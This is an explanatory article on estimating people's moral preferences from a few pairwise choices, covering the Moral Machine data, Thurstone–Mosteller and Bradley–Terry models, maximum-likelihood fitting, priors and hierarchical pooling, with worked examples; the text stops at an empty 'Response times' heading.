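# Learning Moral Preferences from a Few Pairwise Judgements

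## Moral dilemmas as pairwise comparisons

Learning moral preferences from pairwise comparisons is a method for predicting which of two outcomes a person will judge to be morally better. Computer scientists and psychologists have developed it since about 2016. In each pairwise comparison, a respondent sees two outcomes side by side and picks one. Researchers describe each outcome by its features, which are measurable properties such as the number of children who survive. From the respondent's choices, they estimate a weight vector, a list of numbers for how much the respondent cares about each feature. They can then use the weights to predict the respondent's answers to new dilemmas. Researchers hope a machine that must act in a moral dilemma, with nobody to ask, could use such predictions for many people.

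The idea goes back to *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017). They wanted a general way for AI systems to make moral decisions, instead of ad-hoc rules for each application. They suggested, among other things, collecting human judgements on dilemmas, writing each dilemma as a list of morally relevant features, and training a model on the result. People disagree about which features matter and how much, but Conitzer and colleagues did not think a moral AI system had to settle the disagreement. It could adopt the values of one person or group, use only the values everyone shares, or decide by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". Later researchers built the voting option.

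Conitzer and colleagues also considered the objection that a machine that learns from human judgements can never be morally better than humans. They replied that aggregating judgements could cancel out individuals' idiosyncratic mistakes. That is plausible, but aggregation would preserve a prejudice that most respondents share.

### One dilemma in numbers

The largest collection of moral comparisons comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and their collaborators opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe a typical dilemma from it in *The Moral Machine experiment*. A self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The respondent is asked "What should the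 self-driving car do?" and clicks on one of two pictures.

Researchers turn the pictures into data by counting who survives. The table below follows *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), which records the characters that each choice saves. The last row is a head count, which *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) includes as a separate feature.

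| Feature (among those who survive) | Stay on course | Swerve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly men | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Elderly women | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Men | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Women | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Boys | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Each of the 15 other character types | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passengers | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Pedestrians crossing on red | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Number of characters | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The two middle columns are the feature vectors of the two outcomes. Kim and colleagues write the answer as 1 for swerving and 0 for staying on course.

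Anything the two outcomes have in common cancels, so only the differences matter for estimating weights. Three characters survive either way, so this dilemma carries no information about whether the respondent prefers to save more lives. It does test preferences about age, obedience to the law, and passengers versus pedestrians, but all at once. A respondent who keeps the car on course may favour the boy, blame the pedestrians for crossing on red, or think that a car should protect its passengers. The respondent may also just dislike swerving into anyone, a motive for which Noothigattu and colleagues have no feature. Separating these motives requires further dilemmas that combine the same ingredients differently.

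### The Moral Machine and its findings

The website generates those combinations in sessions of 13 dilemmas. Each dilemma sets one group of one to five characters against another, drawn from 20 types: men, women, boys, girls, elderly people, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, large people, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One dilemma in each session is entirely random. The other 12 consist of two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and number of characters. The software also randomises which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice. In every dilemma, it is certain who will live or die and who is a doctor or a criminal. Awad and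 colleagues call this assumption technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project tractable.

Noothigattu and colleagues, the first to publish on these data, worked with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, which is 14 per person on average. By December 2017 Awad and colleagues had 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories. (Counts of users do not quite agree: Kim and colleagues put the number at over 3 million as early as October 2017.)

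For each attribute, Awad and colleagues computed how much more often respondents spared characters who had it than characters who had its opposite, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The difference for age was 0.49, which means that respondents chose the young in roughly 75 of 100 dilemmas between a young group and an old one. Respondents also spared women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over the homeless, but these preferences were weaker.

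The result on age conflicts with a 2017 ruling by the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government which follows such a rule will have to explain itself when a car sacrifices a child, but they did not conclude that the commission was wrong.

Preferences also varied by country. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues found three clusters, which they named Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and countries with French influence, showed a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. Respondents in countries with a stronger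 rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers, and respondents in more unequal countries gave more weight to social status.

The respondents were self-selected. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27 per cent of those whose demographics are available were women. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the census, the effects kept their direction and order, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. In another check, which bears more directly on the quality of single answers, respondents who opened the written description of a dilemma showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures. Some of the others may have misread the icons, or careful people may be more likely to open descriptions. In either case, part of what looks like moral indifference in these data may be inattention.

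A more basic problem for predicting individuals is that the averages do not show how preferences vary from person to person. A 75 per cent preference for the young could mean that everybody leans mildly that way, or that three quarters of people always save the young and one quarter always save the old. These two populations would need very different models. Demographic data do not help much in distinguishing them. Among the 492,921 users who filled in the survey, Awad and colleagues found that age, education, gender, income, politics and religion had no sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences they measured. Learning what one person values requires that person's own answers and a model of how values produce answers.

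### Scores, noise and choice probabilities

Nearly all of this research uses the random utility model. Each outcome's score is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. For each choice, the model adds random noise to each score, and the person picks the outcome with the higher total. The person therefore picks the better outcome more often than not, and noise reverses the choice less often as the gap between the original scores widens. The noise represents everything the features miss, such as a passing mood or a slip of the finger.

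Two forms are common, and they differ in the shape of the noise. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model it is normally distributed. Noothigattu and colleagues give the noise on each outcome a variance of 1/2, so that the difference between two independent outcomes has a variance of exactly 1. If s(a) and s(b) are the scores, then

P(a over b) = Φ(s(a) − s(b)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is the form Kim and colleagues use, the choice probability follows a logistic curve:

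P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

An invented respondent to the dilemma above gives a weight of 0.5 to a man of any age, 0.6 to a woman of any age, 0.7 to a boy, −0.1 to each pedestrian who crosses on red, and 0 to being a passenger. Staying on course saves a man, a woman and a boy and scores 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.8. Swerving saves two elderly men and an elderly woman, all crossing on red, and scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The difference is 0.5, whatever the weight on the number of characters, because each option saves three. With normal noise, the respondent keeps the car on course with probability Φ(0.5), about 0.69; with the logistic form, the probability is about 0.62. If the difference were 2, these probabilities would be about 0.98 and 0.88.

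Most of this gap comes from the models' different units. A logistic difference of 0.81 also gives a probability of 0.69, so one model's weights look larger than the other's even where both describe the same behaviour. This alone makes it a mistake to compare raw weights across studies.

The model also links different comparisons to one another. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three imaginary patients and 100 respondents for each pair. Suppose 63 choose patient a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. The paper uses the older form of the Bradley–Terry model, where each patient has a positive value p and a beats b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)); the score is the logarithm of p. The best fit gives a, b and c the values 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, and predicts 64, 71 and 59 choices.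 The fit is close but not exact because only ratios of the values matter, which leaves two free numbers to account for three observed frequencies. Using fewer free numbers than comparisons also makes prediction possible with dozens of features and millions of possible dilemmas, provided that people's judgements really are related in the way the model assumes.

These scores describe how often respondents choose one option over another. If respondents prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, the model gives the young patient a value of p nine times the old patient's. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that this does not mean society values the young patient's life nine times as much. When nine in ten choices favor the young patient, the odds are the same whether respondents see a small or a large difference between the two patients.

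### Why researchers ask for comparisons

A pairwise comparison demands less of respondents than stating their principles, because they need only a view on one case and no theory behind it. Asking people for their principles, or taking principles from moral philosophy, would be simpler, but Noothigattu and colleagues see the main obstacle to automated ethics as the lack of a formal specification of the correct principles, which ethicists have argued about for centuries. Freedman and colleagues add that existing moral theories are too vague to implement, even if someone could justify choosing one.

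Ratings are a more serious alternative, and Noothigattu and colleagues do not argue against them, since the website had already fixed the format. There is still a fair case for pairs. If respondents scored each outcome from 1 to 10, one person's 7 might mean what another person means by 4, and an average would mix moral views with habits of using the scale. Choosing between two outcomes requires no shared scale. It also resembles the decision the machine will face, since a car with failed brakes has to pick an outcome. The drawback is that each choice yields only one binary digit and does not directly measure how strongly the respondent feels. A later section discusses this and other objections to forced choices.

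Researchers have also applied the method to decisions that don't involve cars. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and used the answers to break ties in a kidney-matching algorithm. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built *WeBuildAI*, a food donation system in which models of donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff vote on where a delivery should go.

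### Fourteen answers and some twenty weights

The Moral Machine has far more respondents than these other projects, but far fewer answers per respondent relative to what researchers want to learn. Noothigattu and colleagues use 23 features: the 20 character counts, the relation to the car, the legality of the crossing and the head count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the food-donation data and a later kidney dataset, both of which differ sharply from the Moral Machine data.

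| Data | Answers per person | Features | Answers per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars (Noothigattu and colleagues) | about 14 | 23 | 0.6 |
| Food donation (*Algorithmic Impact*) | 45 | 7 | 6 |
| Kidney patients (Freedman and colleagues) | 28 | 3 | 9 |
| Kidney patients, later data (*Algorithmic Impact*) | about 400 | 5 | 80 |

One person's data cannot determine that person's weight vector when there are fewer answers than weights. Each answer constrains the weights along one direction, given by the column of differences in the first table, so 14 answers constrain at most 14 of the 23 directions. The weights can vary freely along the remaining directions without changing the probability of any observed answer. One of these directions would remain unconstrained however many questions a person answered, because the head count is the sum of the 20 character counts. Raising the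 head count's weight and lowering every character's weight by the same amount leaves all scores unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, but the others can, because a new dilemma may depend on a trade-off that the respondent never faced.

Noise adds to the problem. A full session contains two dilemmas that focus on age. Suppose a respondent favours the young, and the score difference is 0.5 in both dilemmas. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the chance that both answers favour the young is 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48 per cent. The answers split about 43 per cent of the time. Both favour the old nearly 10 per cent of the time, and anyone who took those answers at face value would infer the opposite of the respondent's preference.

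Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 comparisons may be too few for very accurate models of individual voters. They still fitted a separate model to each of the 1.3 million voters, expecting much of the noise to cancel when they averaged the models. Kim and colleagues instead use what they learn about a group to help estimate each member's preferences.

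## Learning each person's values separately

Noothigattu and colleagues' system has four steps. The first two collect comparisons from each voter and fit a model to them, producing one weight vector per person. The last two average the vectors and pick an outcome by vote. They suggest asking each voter to make a few dozen comparisons, and they think paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could supply an adequate dataset. They got far more voters from the Moral Machine, but only about 14 answers from each.

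The researchers could have fitted a single weight vector to all 18 million answers, which is plenty of data for about twenty weights. But a pooled model treats disagreement between people as one person's inconsistency. It would describe a population split three to one over saving the young as one person who saves them three times in four. Separate models can keep the two groups distinct, which matters in a system where each person is supposed to have a vote.

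### Fitting by maximum likelihood

To fit a model to one voter, Noothigattu and colleagues use maximum likelihood: they look for the weights that make the voter's actual answers as probable as possible. Write X for the feature vector of the outcome that the voter chose in a comparison, Z for the one the voter rejected, and β for the weight vector. The difference between the two scores is then β·(X − Z), the weighted sum of the feature differences, and in the Thurstone–Mosteller model the voter makes this choice with probability Φ(β·(X − Z)). The model treats answers as independent, so their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the voter's comparisons j:

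L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β·(Xⱼ − Zⱼ)).

The fitted weight vector is the β that makes L(β) largest.

An example with an invented voter who has given three answers shows how this works. The only two features are the number of children saved and the number of adults saved.

| Answer | Chosen | Rejected | X − Z (children, adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one child | one adult | (1, −1) |
| 2 | two adults | one child | (−1, 2) |
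| 3 | two children | five adults | (2, −5) |

No weights agree with all three answers. Answer 2 implies that two children count for less than four adults, while answer 3 implies that they count for more than five. (A negative weight on adults doesn't help, since answer 2 would then put a child below an adult, against answer 1.) The voter may have slipped somewhere, or may not add up lives in the way the model assumes. Maximum likelihood finds the best compromise:

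| Child's weight | Adult's weight | P(answer 1) | P(answer 2) | P(answer 3) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 1.02 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.185 |

The weights in the second row agree with answers 1 and 2 but make answer 3 nearly impossible, so they do worse than coin tosses. The third row is the maximum. Under its weights, a child is worth four adults and answer 2 was probably a slip.

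Each answer pulls the weights in the direction of its difference vector, more strongly the less probable the current weights make that answer. At the maximum, the pulls cancel. Here, answer 2 pulls three times as strongly as each of the others, and the sum is (1, −1) + 3 × (−1, 2) + (2, −5) = (0, 0).

The pull of an answer always weakens as its score difference grows, which means that log Φ is concave. The score difference is linear in the weights, and a sum of concave functions is concave, so L(β) is concave. It has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, and a routine that keeps moving uphill will approach the highest value from any starting point. This matters for 1.3 million fits because nobody can inspect each one or rerun it from several starting points to check the result. Noothigattu and colleagues say that concavity lets them learn the preferences of millions of voters. Concavity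 depends on the assumption that scores are weighted sums, and they acknowledge that richer scores would need new methods.

### The test on simulated voters

To check the learning step, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters whose weight vectors they knew. The main test had 20 voters and 10 features. The simulated voters answered pairwise comparisons, and the researchers fitted a weight vector to each voter's answers. For new sets of five options, the researchers found the group's winner once with the true weights and once with the fitted ones, and recorded how often the two winners matched. They chose each winner by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. An appendix repeats the test with one setting changed at a time.

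| Simulation | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| Main test (20 voters, 10 features, 5 options) | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Picking one of the five options at random would match 20 per cent of the time, so the method clearly learns something about each voter's preferences. The number of features affects accuracy the most. With 20 features and 100 comparisons per voter, the method does only a little better than with 10 features and 30 comparisons.

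The test is easy in an important respect, because the simulated voters choose by weighted sums plus normal noise, just as the model assumes. The results show that the fitting procedure works if people choose this way, but they can't show whether people do.

These group match rates are also weak evidence of how accurately each individual was modelled. Doubling the number of voters from 20 to 40 cut the error rate by about a third at both 30 and 100 comparisons, even though no voter answered more questions and no individual model became more accurate. Errors in individual models partly cancel in the group's choice, so the group's winner can match 84.3 per cent of the time even if many of the individual models are poor.

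Noothigattu and colleagues say they could not repeat this test with real people because nobody knows which outcome the 1.3 million voters would choose collectively. That is a good reason not to test the group's winner, but they could have tested the individual models by fitting each one to some of the voter's answers and predicting the rest. Kim and colleagues did this with data from the same website, using eight answers from each respondent for fitting and five for testing. The accuracy figures that Noothigattu and colleagues give for the Moral Machine data concern the averaging step, and compare the fitted models with the average of those models.

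The simulations also have more answers per feature than the Moral Machine. Even the hardest case, with 30 comparisons and 20 features, has 1.5, compared with about 0.6 for the Moral Machine.

### More weights than answers

With so few answers, the fitting procedure runs into a problem more basic than inaccuracy: there may be no best weight vector to find. Without the redundant head count, there are 22 independent features. Take a voter with 14 answers, and suppose that none of the 14 difference vectors is a combination of the others (they are linearly independent). Then the 14 equations

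β·(Xⱼ − Zⱼ) = 1

have a solution, since there are more unknowns than equations. This β puts every chosen outcome ahead of the rejected one by exactly 1, so it agrees with all 14 answers. The probability of the whole set of answers is then 0.84 multiplied by itself 14 times, or about 0.09. Doubling every weight doubles every lead and raises the probability to 0.72. Tripling the weights raises it to 0.98. Larger weights always fit better, so the likelihood gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it, and no finite weight vector is the best.

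The argument holds whatever the voter answered. If the voter had clicked at random or given the opposite answer to every question, another weight vector would have fitted those answers perfectly too. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model has captured anything about the person.

Real voters may contradict themselves. If two dilemmas pose the same trade-off and the voter resolves it differently each time, no weights agree with both answers, and the likelihood cannot approach 1. Even then, 14 answers leave at least eight of the 22 directions unconstrained, so there is no single best vector.

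Even with more answers than features, the likelihood may have no finite maximum. Candès and Sur (2018) studied this problem for logistic regression, the standard statistical method behind the Bradley–Terry model, in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. A finite maximum exists only if every possible weight vector gets at least one answer wrong, and they note that the same condition applies with normal noise. They then calculated how many answers are needed to meet this condition when features follow a normal distribution and both features and answers are numerous. If a person's answers are unrelated to the features, a finite maximum almost always exists with more than two answers per feature and almost never with fewer. People with clear preferences need to give more than two answers per feature, because they contradict themselves less often.

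For 22 features, this rule requires about 44 answers from a person who clicks at random, and more from a person with firm views. The rule is only a rough guide here, though 14 answers is far below 44. Moral Machine features are small whole numbers, and Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) found in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that with two-valued features the result depends heavily on the person's weights.

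By the same rule, nearly all the simulated voters with 20 features and 30 comparisons would have had no finite best fit, yet the group's winner was correct 74.6 per cent of the time. This can happen because the fitting routine stops when further steps improve the likelihood by less than some tolerance, and returns the weights it has reached. Their overall size depends on the tolerance, but the ratios between them can still be informative, and those ratios determine which option scores highest. But a routine that starts with all weights at zero and follows the gradient of the likelihood never moves in a direction that no answer constrains, so it implicitly treats untested trade-offs as matters of indifference.

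### What a penalty or prior changes

Statisticians usually deal with runaway weights by making large weights costly. They maximise

L(β) − (sum of squared weights) / 2v

instead of L(β) alone. The second term is a penalty, and a smaller v makes it harsher. It has the same effect as a prior, an assumption made before seeing any answers, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. L(β) can never exceed zero, while the penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, so there is now exactly one best weight vector, however few answers the person gave.

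The fit then depends on v, and the analyst's choice of v can decide whether a child or an adult counts for more. Without answer 3, the invented voter's two remaining answers are consistent with each other. The voter saves one child over one adult, and two adults over one child. Any weights that put a child between one and two adults fit both answers, and plain maximum likelihood has no finite solution. With v = 10, the penalised fit gives a child 1.88 and an adult 1.39. With v = 1, it gives a child 0.26 and an adult 0.32. With these second weights, the model gives a probability of about 52 per cent that the voter would save an adult rather than a child, although the voter chose the child in the only such comparison. This happens because answer 2 involves two adults, so a small increase in the adult's weight improves the fit to that answer a lot and adds little to the penalty.

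Hundreds of answers would outweigh any reasonable prior, but 14 answers can't when there are 22 independent features. Along the directions the answers don't test, the estimate stays at the prior's mean. If that mean is zero, the estimate implies that the person doesn't care, even though no question tested this. An analyst can avoid this mistake by also reporting the uncertainty, which remains as large along those directions as it was in the prior.

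A better prior would be centred on what people typically value, and the next section describes how Kim and colleagues learn such a prior from a group. One of the models they compared it with gives each respondent a separate normal prior, so no one's answers affect anyone else's estimate. That model's accuracy therefore did not improve as they added respondents.

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove a stronger result of this kind for a different model, in which each person has an ideal item and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Everyone shares the same measure of closeness, which the analyst doesn't know. If each person answers no more questions than there are features, then in general even answers from infinitely many people reveal nothing about this measure, because each new person adds another unknown ideal. The result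 doesn't carry over directly to weighted sums, where a few answers from each of many people can reveal the average weights, given some assumption about how weights vary in the population. But the analyst has to estimate the average from everyone's answers together. Fitting each person separately and then averaging relies on the errors cancelling.

### When errors cancel and when they do not

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest two remedies for the shortage of answers: Kim and colleagues' method and the approach of the food-donation project, where many stakeholders answered up to 100 comparisons and the models predicted about 90 per cent of choices. They use their argument that noise cancels in the later steps to address the related concern that Moral Machine users may be poorly informed or may not think for long.

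If individual errors are independent and have a mean of zero, the error of an average over 1.3 million people is more than a thousand times smaller than a typical individual's. Most of the error from accidental clicks would cancel out. So would much of the distortion from a general dislike of swerving, for which the model has no feature. The website randomises which group the car kills if it stays on course, so the dislike doesn't systematically favour either kind of group and acts mainly as extra noise.

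Adding more respondents does not cancel out errors that everyone makes in the same direction. If many respondents mistake the picture of an executive for an ordinary man, the average weight for executives will be wrong even in a very large sample.

The fitting procedure also creates errors of this kind. Chardon and colleagues explain that when a person's preferences are strong relative to the noise, maximum likelihood tends to be overconfident. It may estimate the ratios between the weights well but get their overall size badly wrong. When the answers are almost perfectly consistent, the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. These errors mostly make the weights too large, so averaging over many people does not cancel them out.

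Overestimated weights would do little harm if everyone's were too large by the same factor, since the ratios would stay the same. But the factor depends on how consistent a person's answers were and, for runaway fits, on when the computer stopped. Suppose nine voters have a weight of −0.3 on some feature and a tenth, whose fit ran away, has a weight of 5. The average is +0.23, which has the opposite sign to nine of the ten weights. A penalty limits this damage but makes some weights too small. If everybody's true weight on a feature is 1, and half of them never face a dilemma that tests it, their estimates stay at 0 and the average can't rise much above 0.5. The average for a feature that everybody's dilemmas test would shrink less, so the averaged model would understate the less-tested feature by comparison.

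Cancellation also improves only the group result, because a model that is wrong about one voter stays wrong about that voter even if errors about other voters balance it out. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to predict individuals' judgements or let their separate models vote.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies voting rules that share influence fairly over a series of decisions, using the Moral Machine data as a test case. It notes that models built on 13 comparisons per respondent have low accuracy, so it fits one model per country instead. Each country's model is based on far more answers, but the pooling problem remains within each country.

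## Estimating one person's values with the help of a group

Most people who use the Moral Machine would save a child before a cat, so the next respondent probably would too. Fitting each respondent separately ignores this information. Kim and colleagues use a hierarchical model, which treats each person's weights as drawn from a group distribution and estimates both together. The group distribution provides a first estimate of a person's weights, and that person's answers revise it.

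### Learning morals from other people's choices

The model grew out of a theory of how children form general moral views when they mostly see adults make particular choices about particular people. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) propose that a child works out how much weight adults give to six abstract relationships: self, kin, members of one's own group, people in general, people with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community.

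In the theory, person i cares about an outcome to the degree

U(i) = (1 − γ) × R(i) + γ × Σⱼ α(i, j) × R(j).

R(j) is the welfare of person j, γ is how much i cares about others compared with self, and α(i, j) is the sum of i's weights on all the relationships that hold between i and j. Suppose an adult gives kin a weight of 0.3, group members 0.1 and people in general 0.1. A sibling in the same group then counts for 0.5, and a stranger outside the group counts for 0.1. A child who has worked out these three weights can predict how the adult would treat a cousin the child has never met. Adults sometimes pick the option with the lower U. When there are two options, the probability of choosing each one follows the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model.

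A child sees few choices by any one adult. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore assume that adults' weights are normally distributed around their group's norm, and that the child estimates the norm and the individual weights together. They simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups, with a learner who mostly watched its kin and its own group. The learner quickly worked out the weights of those close to it but remained very uncertain about members of the other group. Because the learner already knew the correct form of the model, the simulation is evidence that such learning is possible, but not that children do it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their choice of distributions provisional.

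Kim and colleagues kept the abstract weights, the logistic choice rule and the group norm. They left out the other half of the theory, which concerns how children decide whose values to adopt. Since the characters in the Moral Machine are strangers to the respondent, features such as age replace relationships such as kinship. Kim and colleagues also let the weights vary together, whereas the 2017 simulations let each weight vary independently.

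### From 24 counts to 18 features

Kim (2018) names three mechanisms that help infer values from few answers in his master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*: abstraction, the relation between individuals and their society, and response times. Abstraction is the simplest. Each outcome starts as a list Θ of 24 counts, 20 for character types and four for factors such as crossing on red. Kim and colleagues multiply this list by an 18-by-24 matrix A of zeros and ones. Each row stands for an abstract feature, such as "old", "female" or "doctor", and has a 1 in the column of every character with that feature.

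In the dilemma from the opening section, swerving saves two elderly men and one elderly woman. The row for "old" has a 1 in both of those columns, so the outcome gets 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 on that feature. The row for "female" gives it a 1. With w for the person's weight vector, the outcome's score is

u(Θ) = w·(AΘ),

and the probability of swerving is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

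Answers about elderly men now help predict answers about elderly women, because both depend on the weight for "old". But because the weight is shared, the model can't describe a respondent who cares about age only in men. Kim and colleagues chose the features by hand and left learning them from data to future work.

Eighteen weights are still too many for one person's eight or thirteen answers.

### Each person as a draw from a group

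The rest of the information comes from other people. Kim and colleagues assume that the weight vector of person i is a draw from a multivariate normal distribution:

w(i) ~ Normal(group mean, Σ).

The group mean is a vector of 18 weights, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. Σ is an 18 × 18 covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are variances, which are large for features on which members disagree. The other entries show which weights vary together. For example, Kim and colleagues expect that a culture which values infants highly will also value pregnancy highly.

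Nobody knows the group mean or Σ in advance, so the model estimates them along with the individual weights. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any combination of these unknowns, given the answers, is proportional to

P(answers | individual weights) × P(individual weights | group mean, Σ) × P(group mean) × P(Σ).

The first factor is higher for weights that make the observed answers probable, and the second is higher for weights that look like draws from one group. The last two factors are priors on the group.

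The prior on the group mean is a normal distribution with mean zero and the same covariance Σ. It has the same effect as adding one respondent who is indifferent to every feature. This pulls the mean of a group of four noticeably towards zero, but hardly changes the mean of a group of 128.

For Σ, Kim and colleagues use the LKJ prior, which bears the initials of the statisticians Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe. It gives a matrix of correlations a prior density proportional to its determinant raised to the power η − 1, and they set η to 2. With two features whose correlation is r, the determinant is 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.8 gets 36 per cent of the density of a zero correlation. With 18 features, the same setting is much stricter: each correlation has a prior standard deviation of only about 0.22, and it takes a lot of evidence to establish one of 0.8. That caution is reasonable when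 there are 153 correlations to estimate. (An LKJ prior covers correlations only, and Kim and colleagues don't say what they assumed about the variances.)

Kim and colleagues illustrate the model with 99 randomly chosen respondents from Denmark, who gave 1,287 answers in total. The model has more unknowns than there are answers: 1,782 individual weights, 18 group means and 171 distinct entries in Σ. The fit is possible only because the model assumes that the Danes resemble one another. Kim and colleagues point to differences between three respondents' fitted weights, but they did not test predictions on the Danish data, so the differences could partly reflect noise.

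### Partial pooling in numbers

Statisticians call this compromise between a person's own data and the group's partial pooling. For a single weight with normally distributed errors, it comes down to a weighted average, which *PEBS* (2026) applies to people who rate text for language models:

pooled estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × group mean,

ω = between-person variance / (between-person variance + error variance).

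The between-person variance measures how much people's true weights differ. The error variance measures how far an estimate based only on one person's answers is likely to be from their true weight, and it falls as they answer more questions.

Suppose the group mean weight for some feature is 1.0, the between-person variance is 0.25, and the estimate from one person's answers alone is 3.0.

| Error variance | ω | Pooled estimate |
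|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20 | 0.20 × 3.0 + 0.80 × 1.0 = 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71 | 0.71 × 3.0 + 0.29 × 1.0 = 2.4 |

In the first row, the estimate of 3.0 is so imprecise that it more likely comes from a fairly ordinary person who gave some odd answers than from someone who really is four standard deviations from the mean. In the second row, the person's answers are ten times as informative, so the final estimate depends mostly on them rather than on the group.

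The between-person variance also has to be estimated from the data. The raw estimates include errors, so they vary more than people's true weights. If the raw estimates have a variance of 1.25 and the error variance is 1.0, the between-person variance is the remaining 0.25.

A person with 14 answers and 22 unknown weights may have no finite estimate of their own to put into this average. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes an equivalent form that avoids the problem, in which the analyst penalises weights for their distance from the population mean. With L(β) for the log-likelihood of the person's answers and μ for the group mean, the pooled estimate is the β that maximises

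L(β) − ½ (β − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (β − μ).

This is the penalty from the previous section with two changes. It pulls weights towards μ instead of zero, and the data determine its strength through Σ. If none of the person's answers bear on a trade-off, the estimate for that trade-off stays at the group's typical view instead of at indifference.

The covariance matrix also lets an answer about one feature change the estimate for another. In the first row of the table, the estimate of the person's weight moved from the group mean of 1.0 to 1.4, a shift of 0.4. Suppose a second feature has the same between-person variance, its weight has a correlation of 0.8 with the first weight, and none of the person's answers bear on it. The best estimate of the second weight then moves by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 from its group mean. A person who has shown unusual concern for infants will therefore get a higher predicted weight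 on pregnant women without having faced a dilemma that includes one. An error in the estimated correlation would make the size or direction of this shift wrong.

### The prediction test

Kim and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 randomly selected respondents, using each person's first 13 judgements. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. For each person in a sample, they used the first eight judgements for fitting and predicted the other five. They compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones.

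| Model | Weight vectors | What the weights are on | What one person's answers reveal about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | One for everybody | 24 characters and factors | Everything, since all share one vector |
| Shared feature weights | One for everybody | 18 features | Everything, since all share one vector |
| Separate weights | One per person | 18 features | Nothing |
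| Hierarchical model | One per person | 18 features | The group mean and covariance |

As the samples grew, the hierarchical model and both models with shared weights became more accurate, but the model with separate weights did not. Kim and colleagues plot these accuracies but do not state them in the text.

They interpret the gap between the curves for the two shared-weight models as the gain from abstraction, because those models differ only in whether they use characters or features. They interpret the gap between shared feature weights and the hierarchical model as the gain from letting people differ, and the gap between separate weights and the hierarchical model as the gain from using the group's data.

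Of these gains, the one from abstraction is the most clearly isolated. The hierarchical model differs from the separate-weights model in several ways, since it learns the group's mean, the variance of each weight and all the correlations. The mean alone could account for most of the gain, because the separate-weights model starts by assuming no preferences and has to learn from eight answers that a respondent prefers children to cats. Kim and colleagues did not separately test the correlations, which are their main technical addition to the 2017 theory. That would have required another benchmark, a hierarchical model without correlations.

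The test also did not measure national or cultural norms, because Kim and colleagues treated each random sample of users as one group, wherever its members lived. Using groups whose members have more in common might improve accuracy further, but smaller groups would give less data about each norm.

### Response times

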